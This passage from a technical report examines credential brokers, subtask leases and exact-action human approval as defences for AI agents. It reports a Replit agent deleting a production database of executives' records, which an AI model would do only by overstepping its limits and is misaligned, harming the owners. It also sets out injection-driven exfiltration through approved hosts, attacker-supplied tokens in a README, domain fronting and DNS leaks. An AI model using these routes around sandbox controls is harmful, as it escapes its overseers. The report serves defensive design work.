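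Studio also gives each flow its own limited identity, so a flow that sends email can't open files in Google Drive. This alone wouldn't prevent the leak in IT Brew's example. If the flow's owner can read the finance director's messages, permission to use email lets the flow both find the information and send it out. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, one of the executives Alger quotes, recommends never letting one workflow both read sensitive data and reply through a channel open to strangers. Silverlock's Agent Access Model similarly removes outside contact before the agent reads confidential data.

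The broker needs these rules even if it has a list of approved hosts, because data can leave through an approved host. The coding agent has to reach the code host, where anybody can open an account and many pages are public. It could post customer records in a public comment there without contacting any unapproved host. To prevent this, the broker must restrict the agent to a specific account and repository as well as a specific host, and refuse to send confidential data anywhere public.

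The broker also needs to filter the service's replies, since they can repeat a credential. A search for the exact token will miss one that the service has encoded differently, so it is safer for the broker to return only the fields the task needs. For example, a test that creates an order might get back the order number and status, without the headers or error text.

All these rules depend on recognising confidential data, which is hard after a model has summarised or translated it. Kodathala describes a system, CaMeL, that does not rely on the model to recognise it. CaMeL turns the user's request into an explicit program before untrusted data can influence the steps, then tracks where each piece of data goes. That should work well for a task whose steps follow from the request, but the steps in a search for a bug depend on what the agent finds.

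### Approving the exact action

A person can stop a request that no rule covers. Lemkin tried to make this possible by directing the agent to show all changes first, but that relied on the agent to ask. A broker can enforce the review by holding the request until someone approves it.

In the UT Austin slides' design, a person must approve one exact action, not a goal. Someone who approves "fix the grades and notify everyone" leaves the agent to choose the students, the marks and the recipients. Instead, the agent prepares a full description of the action, including its targets, values and timing, and the conditions it assumes, such as that no student has started the quiz. The approval contains a digest of that description, the approver's name, an expiry time fifteen minutes away and a single-use number. Just before acting, the program checks that the description and conditions still hold.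 If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request. If nobody is available to approve, it doesn't treat silence as permission.

Asking for approval of every action would make an agent useless, so the slides match the control to the consequences. Reading files and running tests need no approval. Sending email, publishing grades and deploying software need one person to approve the exact action, and deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure. Google asks for approval at similar points. For example, a flow in Studio can need its owner's permission to email someone outside the organisation. Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026) reports that Google has also added human checks on local writes and commands to CodeMender, its tool for fixing software vulnerabilities. The article also describes a Google-managed vault for agents'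 credentials. An organisation that uses the vault still needs the human checks.

How well approval works depends on what the approver sees and how carefully they read it. An approver might have allowed the Replit command if it was described as "update the database structure", but probably not if it was described as "delete 1,200 executives' records". For the report, the approver needs to see the address and the number of customers. An approver who has already seen forty harmless requests from the agent that day may not read the forty-first. Holding a task's outside effects until the end, as Cordon does, would let one person review them together.

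### How far each reply narrows misuse

| Defence | Report emailed to a stranger | Replit deletion | Stranger's question to a support inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on host and method | Allows it | Stops it if development agents can't reach production | Allows it |
| Checked arguments | Stops it if the rule lists recipients | Stops it if the rule excludes deletions | Stops it only if nobody may ask for that email this way |
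| Requester's permissions | Allows it if the developer may send such reports | Allows it, since the database was Lemkin's | Stops it |
| Rules on data | Stops it if they recognise the customer data | Allows it, since no data leaves | Stops it if they recognise the confidential email |
| Approval of the exact action | Stops it if the approver notices the address | Stops it if the approver sees what will disappear | Stops it if someone other than the stranger must approve |

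Defences further down the table are generally stronger and more demanding, but they can't replace those above them. Checking the requester's permissions solves Noma's problem but not Replit's, where simply separating the databases would have been enough. Human approval could stop all three, but it is the only defence here that gets weaker the more an organisation uses it. It makes sense for organisations to block what they can with rules and save human approval for the few actions whose harm depends on context.

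Argument rules would prevent most misuse by the coding agent, because its staging tests use a small set of predictable values. They wouldn't catch the extra line in the release script, so the colleague would still have to look for it in review.

### An experiment in which the baseline fails

Published tests say little about how much these defences reduce misuse, mainly because the unprotected systems so often did no harm. The chance of harm in a trial has two parts:

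chance of harm = chance the agent sends a harmful request × chance the broker allows it

A broker's rules can lower the second part. If the first is zero, as it was in CapSeal's misuse tests, every broker scores perfectly, including one that allows everything. Small tests add uncertainty. When no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true success rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as:

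1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With the 20 trials per model in Kodathala's banking test, the upper limit on the success rate is about 14%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 trials without a success.

A better experiment would start with a broker that limits only hosts and methods. It would use pairs of requests like the two reports, in which the harmful request differs from the harmless one in only one argument. Some of the harmful requests should come from text injected into the user's own session, some from people without permission, and some from the agent's own mistakes. Before testing any defence, the researchers would confirm that the basic broker lets real harm through in a large share of trials. If current models resist the injected text, a script can send the harmful requests instead. The scripted runs measure the broker's part of the formula, and separate runs with live models would estimate the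 other part.

The researchers would then add each defence alone and in combination, and inspect the services afterwards for deleted records and messages that reached the wrong people. People who didn't write the broker's rules should decide what counts as harm, because otherwise a mistake in the rules would go unnoticed, as it could have in Portico's Suite A. Each attack trial needs a matching honest task to show what the defence blocks by mistake, and some of these tasks should include unfamiliar values, such as a new supplier. Testing human approval requires real reviewers and long sessions in which harmful requests are rare, because a reviewer who expects an attack on every screen will catch more attacks than a reviewer who has just approved forty harmless requests.

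## What brokers and leases cost and where they fail

A broker has to read each request to check its arguments and recipients, and has to change the request to add a credential. Sceptics object that brokers can do this for only some protocols and that somebody has to write and maintain the rules. They also warn that moving an organisation's credentials into a broker creates a single, very attractive target for attackers.

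### Protocols that need more than a header

The staging API in the coding example is an easy case because the test sends its token in a header, where the proxy swaps in the real one. Small variations cause trouble. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that its sandboxes replace a custom placeholder in a request's headers but not in its body. Agent Vault, an open-source broker from Infisical, replaces the placeholder wherever it appears. Even that can fail with HTTP Basic authentication, because the client encodes the username and password together, which hides the placeholder from a simple search. AWS's solution for this older method requires someone to write custom code that builds the header each time an agent calls a tool.

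Other protocols require the broker to do more.

| What the service or program expects | What the broker must do instead |
|---|---|
| A request signed with AWS Signature Version 4 | Discard the client's signature and sign the final request |
| Mutual TLS | Hold the client's private key and make its own connection |
| A database login | Follow that database's protocol and log in with the real password |
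| SSH | Sign login challenges, or run the remote command itself |
| A pinned certificate | Make the whole call itself when the agent asks for it |

An AWS secret key never appears in a request. The client uses it to compute a signature, in outline:

signing key = HMAC chain over (secret key, date, region, service)

signature = HMAC(signing key, [time, scope, hash of the request])

A client that signs a request with a placeholder key produces the wrong signature, and replacing text in the request can't fix it. So the proxy in NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* computes a new signature with the real key. Its policy has to name the AWS service for each address, and sometimes the region, because the signature depends on both.

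Large uploads are harder to sign because the proxy must have the whole body before it can hash it. NVIDIA's proxy therefore limits signed bodies to 10 MiB. It can pass larger uploads through with the body unsigned, but it can't reproduce the signatures of clients that sign an upload chunk by chunk. Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin* has a similar limit, and developers have to change a default setting in Amazon's software before some uploads work. Aembit claims that the proxy it sells can stream and sign large uploads, so the limit may be specific to certain products rather than inherent in the method.

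With mutual TLS, the client proves during connection setup that it has a private key, so a broker can't add the credential to a later request. The broker has to terminate the sandbox's connection and open its own to the service using the client's key. Vercel's proxy already opens a separate connection, as Tuttle describes, but adding a header would not satisfy a service that expects a client certificate.

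Suppose the coding agent's tests also connect directly to a Postgres staging database. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* can let the sandbox reach the database, but it ignores any rule for adding credentials to a Postgres connection. The developer would need a broker with a Postgres adapter, or would have to put a password in the sandbox. Aembit's *Database protocol support* shows how specialised this work is, with separate requirements and set-up steps for each type of database. Buyers should also check how a vendor uses the word "brokering". HashiCorp uses it for a Boundary feature that ties a credential to a user's session but still shows the credential to the client.

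Docker forwards the developer's SSH agent into the sandbox by default, though the newest kind of add-on has to request it. Hostile code in the sandbox can't copy the private key, but while the sandbox is running it could log in to any server that accepts the key and that the network rules allow. CapSeal's broker avoids this by running the remote command itself, but it supports only commands that somebody has described in advance.

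Interception also requires the program in the sandbox to trust the broker's certificate. A program with a pinned certificate accepts only the one its developer chose, so it refuses to connect. A Starlog article on one such proxy warns about pinning and about gRPC, a common way for services to call each other. gRPC normally needs HTTP/2, but Upstash downgrades intercepted connections to HTTP/1.1. The developer can remove the pin, have a typed executor make the call, or let the program hold a short-lived credential.

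### Requests that go around the broker

A broker controls only the requests that pass through it. DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* points out that an agent with general internet access can bypass the broker. If the agent finds a token elsewhere, it can call the service directly, and the broker will have no record of the call. DataRobot, which sells software for running agents, recommends blocking every other route for requests that carry credentials.

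Restricting a sandbox's network access takes some care even with a good proxy. Vercel's sandboxes have unrestricted internet access unless the customer changes the default. If the customer allows a range of IP addresses, traffic to those addresses bypasses both the domain rules and the broker. A policy that allows only address ranges also leaves DNS lookups unrestricted, so code can send data out in the names it looks up.

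A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can also let through requests to unapproved sites. A client sends a host name unencrypted when it opens an encrypted connection, then sends one again inside the encrypted request. In domain fronting, hostile code puts an approved name in the unencrypted part and a different one in the encrypted request. If both sites share the same infrastructure, the request may reach the unapproved one. Anthropic warns that its own sandbox proxy has this weakness by default and suggests a proxy that decrypts traffic when the risk matters. Vercel's proxy can prevent domain fronting for a chosen domain by decrypting the request and overwriting the host name inside it.

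An attacker can also supply a credential, for example by putting a token for their own account at the code host in the hostile README. Vercel's customers can tell the proxy to add the organisation's token only on certain paths, but requests to other paths still go through unchanged. The agent could therefore use the attacker's token to upload customer records to the attacker's account on an approved host. To stop this, the customer has to add a final rule that rejects every request the earlier rules didn't match.

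### How the broker recognises its callers

If a broker doesn't check who is calling it, anyone who can send it requests can use the credentials it holds. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* warns that strangers could relay requests through a broker on the public internet, and advises making it reachable only from the agents' private network.

Vercel customers can have sandbox requests forwarded to their own proxy, but the proxy needs to check which project each request came from as well as whether its token is genuine. Each forwarded request carries a signed token that names the sandbox, the project and the team. A valid signature proves that the request came from a Vercel sandbox, but another customer could get a valid token by pointing their own sandbox at the same proxy. Vercel's helper library has checked the project by default since version 5.0.0.

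A broker therefore still needs workload identity, whether it comes from SPIFFE attestation or from the platform identifying which sandbox opened a connection. A stolen identity can do less damage, though, if the broker accepts connections only from the private network, because a thief can't use a copy from outside it.

The broker also has to be isolated from the agent. Infisical advises against relying on separate containers on the same machine for this, because they share an operating-system kernel and one flaw in it could expose everything the broker holds. This is a weakness of the sidecar design. Running the broker on another machine is safer but adds a network trip to every request.

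### LiteLLM and Vercel

Hartman's example of concentrated credentials is the AI gateway LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that an attacker published two malicious versions of its package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, on 24 March 2026. They were available from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) adds that LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted them by 16:00. The company warned anyone who had installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 without specifying an exact version. LiteLLM believes that the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its build pipeline, and that the attacker used stolen credentials to publish the packages.

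The malicious code searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. People could download the package from PyPI for 40 minutes, but a static key stolen that morning would have kept working until its owner replaced it, which is why LiteLLM told affected users to replace every secret on the machine. Hartman cites estimates of more than 300 GB of stolen credentials and about 500,000 affected corporate identities for the attackers' whole campaign. LiteLLM's notice doesn't give the number of credentials its package exposed.

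The LiteLLM case is mixed evidence against brokers. A company that installed the gateway from PyPI that morning could have lost its keys for every provider at once. Companies that used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image fixes the version of each package it depends on. But the malicious code also stole from ordinary machines, including some that installed LiteLLM only because an agent toolkit depended on it. It could have stolen much less from a machine that held only placeholders.

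The other breach began at Context.ai, whose office assistant stored OAuth tokens so that its agents could act in users' other applications. A Vercel employee signed up with their work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says that an intruder in its Amazon cloud systems in March probably took some users' tokens and appears to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account, then their Vercel account, and decrypted environment variables that customers had stored with Vercel.

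Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading it back. The variables it reported as compromised were not marked sensitive, and Vercel told customers to treat any API keys, database passwords or signing keys among them as exposed. It described the affected customers as a limited subset and later found a small number of additional accounts.

Vercel didn't say in its notice how long the attacker could read the variables. Trend Micro dates the first infection at Context.ai to about February 2026, and Vercel and Context.ai both published notices on 19 April, so the chain of attacks lasted about two months. The attacker may have spent much less of that time inside Vercel. Context.ai detected the March intrusion, hired investigators and shut down the affected systems, but didn't learn until April that tokens had probably been stolen too. Shutting down the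 systems that stored the tokens would not have cancelled copies, which work until they expire or Google revokes them.

Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai, and the OAuth Hoarding Problem* blames the accumulation of broad tokens. Arcade has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Vercel's and Context.ai's own notices support much of it. One careless "Allow All" did far more damage because a third party stored the token, which led to a second store of secrets.

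### Making a breached broker less damaging

Spreading credentials across sandboxes doesn't necessarily make them safer. Suppose 100 sandboxes hold the same code-host token, and each has an independent 1% chance of running hostile code this month. The chance that at least one exposes the token is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A broker would have to be very badly run to be as risky as giving every sandbox the same credentials. But if each sandbox has different credentials, compromising one exposes only its own, while compromising the broker could expose them all.

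An organisation can reduce that loss by giving each team or customer separate credentials and storing them separately. Docker makes a service's secret available to every sandbox unless the developer limits it to one. That limit helps if a sandbox is compromised, but not if an attacker takes over the store itself. Protecting one team from a breach of another's store requires separate brokers, or separate encryption keys that no single broker can use all of.

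Hartman would keep stored credentials behind a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without releasing them. This works well for the private keys in SSH and mutual TLS because the device can produce the signatures itself. An API key has to leave the device before the broker can put it in a request, so an attacker who controls the broker at that moment can copy it. Hartman requires the broker to erase each credential from memory immediately after use.

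The separation of policy from delivery helps only if the attacker takes over the policy part, because an attacker who takes over the delivery part can still reach the credentials in active use.

The broker can also use short-lived credentials itself. NVIDIA's gateway can request temporary AWS keys and replace them automatically, which limits how long a stolen copy works. But the gateway needs some permission to request new keys, and an attacker who stays inside can use that permission too. Hartman therefore also recommends planting decoy credentials that no legitimate program would use, so that any attempt to use one raises an alarm. If some of Context.ai's tokens had been decoys, the company might have learned of the theft much sooner.

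### Writing the rules and maintaining the broker

Setting up a broker for common services is now quite easy. Docker's local sandboxes come with rules for eleven services, including GitHub and OpenAI, and one command stores the key on the developer's machine. But ready-made rules are broad because they have to suit everyone. Docker's GitHub rule covers six domains, including one for posting public snippets of text, and Docker's instructions suggest using the token from the developer's GitHub login. An agent could misuse that token on any repository the token gives access to.

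Writing narrower rules requires knowledge of both the service and the proxy. Vercel applies the first rule that matches, so a broad rule placed too early keeps later ones from taking effect. Each update replaces the whole policy, and Vercel doesn't return a complete copy, so the customer has to keep the original. One of NVIDIA's examples gives a sandbox full access to the AWS service that issues temporary credentials. Unless the account's permissions or a filter prevents it, code in that sandbox could request a temporary key and receive it in the reply, which is what the broker is meant to prevent.

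Rules can also fail in unattended jobs. Docker prompts a person to approve each credential that a third-party add-on requests. If an automated job has no saved approval, the sandbox prints a warning and starts without the credential, so the job may fail much later for no obvious reason.

The broker's own software needs upkeep. *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential* (Bhinder, 2026) describes how TRM Labs wanted to use Agent Vault, but Agent Vault couldn't read secrets from HashiCorp's Vault, where TRM kept them. Bhinder added the feature with a coding agent, tested it against a real copy of Vault and had other agents review the code. The tests and review revealed a fault that would have stopped the service from starting and a login token that the program never checked. Bhinder warns that a broker with a bug can leak a key, attach the wrong one or let through requests it should block.

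These accounts describe the work but don't measure it. To judge whether a broker is worthwhile, an organisation would need to know how many hours its staff spend writing rules, how often API changes break those rules and how much legitimate work the rules block.

### What each arrangement costs

| Arrangement | What the agent's code holds | What theft from the sandbox yields | What misuse remains | What somebody must maintain |
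|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static key | The key | All the key's permissions until somebody cancels it | Anything the key permits | A record of every copy, and a way to replace the key |
| Short-lived credential | A token, and often an identity that can renew it | The token's permissions until it expires, or longer if the thief can renew it | Anything the token permits while the agent runs | The identity system, the issuer and its permissions |
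| Broker | A placeholder or session | Nothing that works outside the sandbox, if the broker checks its callers | Any request the rules allow while the sandbox runs | The broker, its rules, its protocol adapters and the blocks on other routes |
| Subtask lease through a broker | A placeholder that works only during one step | The same as with a broker | Any request the rules allow during that step | Everything the broker needs, plus trusted events to open and close each lease |

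CapSeal added very little delay when everything was on one machine. Distance matters more because, as Infisical points out, an agent may make hundreds of calls in a row. If a distant broker adds 40 milliseconds to each of 300 calls, the task takes twelve seconds longer.

A proxy outage is more disruptive than an outage of the service that issues tokens. When a proxy goes down, the agent fails at its next request, whereas an agent with an hour-long token can continue until the token expires. Subtask leases can also interrupt work when everything is running normally, as Portico did in some tests when it closed access too early.

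### When a simpler arrangement is enough

Upstash advises customers to use environment variables for settings that aren't sensitive, or when they trust all the code in the sandbox. They can rarely trust all the code if an agent installs packages, so whether to put a credential in an environment variable usually depends on how much harm it could do.

A static key is reasonable when a thief could do little with it and the owner can limit the loss, as with a free key for public economic statistics. A model-provider key may also be reasonable if it belongs to a separate account with a low spending cap. METR could not set such a cap on the kind of key it lost.

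A short-lived credential is enough for many tasks that use one service with narrow permissions, especially if the work is easy to undo. An agent doesn't need a broker to read one public repository or to run tests against a database of invented records. A short-lived credential also makes sense where a broker would need a special adapter. For the Postgres tests, Vault could create a database user that can reach only the test tables, then delete that user when the tests finish.

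Subtask leases are hardest to justify when an agent needs the same access from start to finish, because the lease would rarely be closed. A broker with fixed rules would give nearly the same protection with less work.

Making a credential less powerful sometimes takes less work than building more protection around it. The staging service in the coding example contains real customers' names and addresses. If the developer replaced them with invented ones, an agent that emailed every order to a stranger would reveal nothing about any customer, whether it held the token or used a broker.
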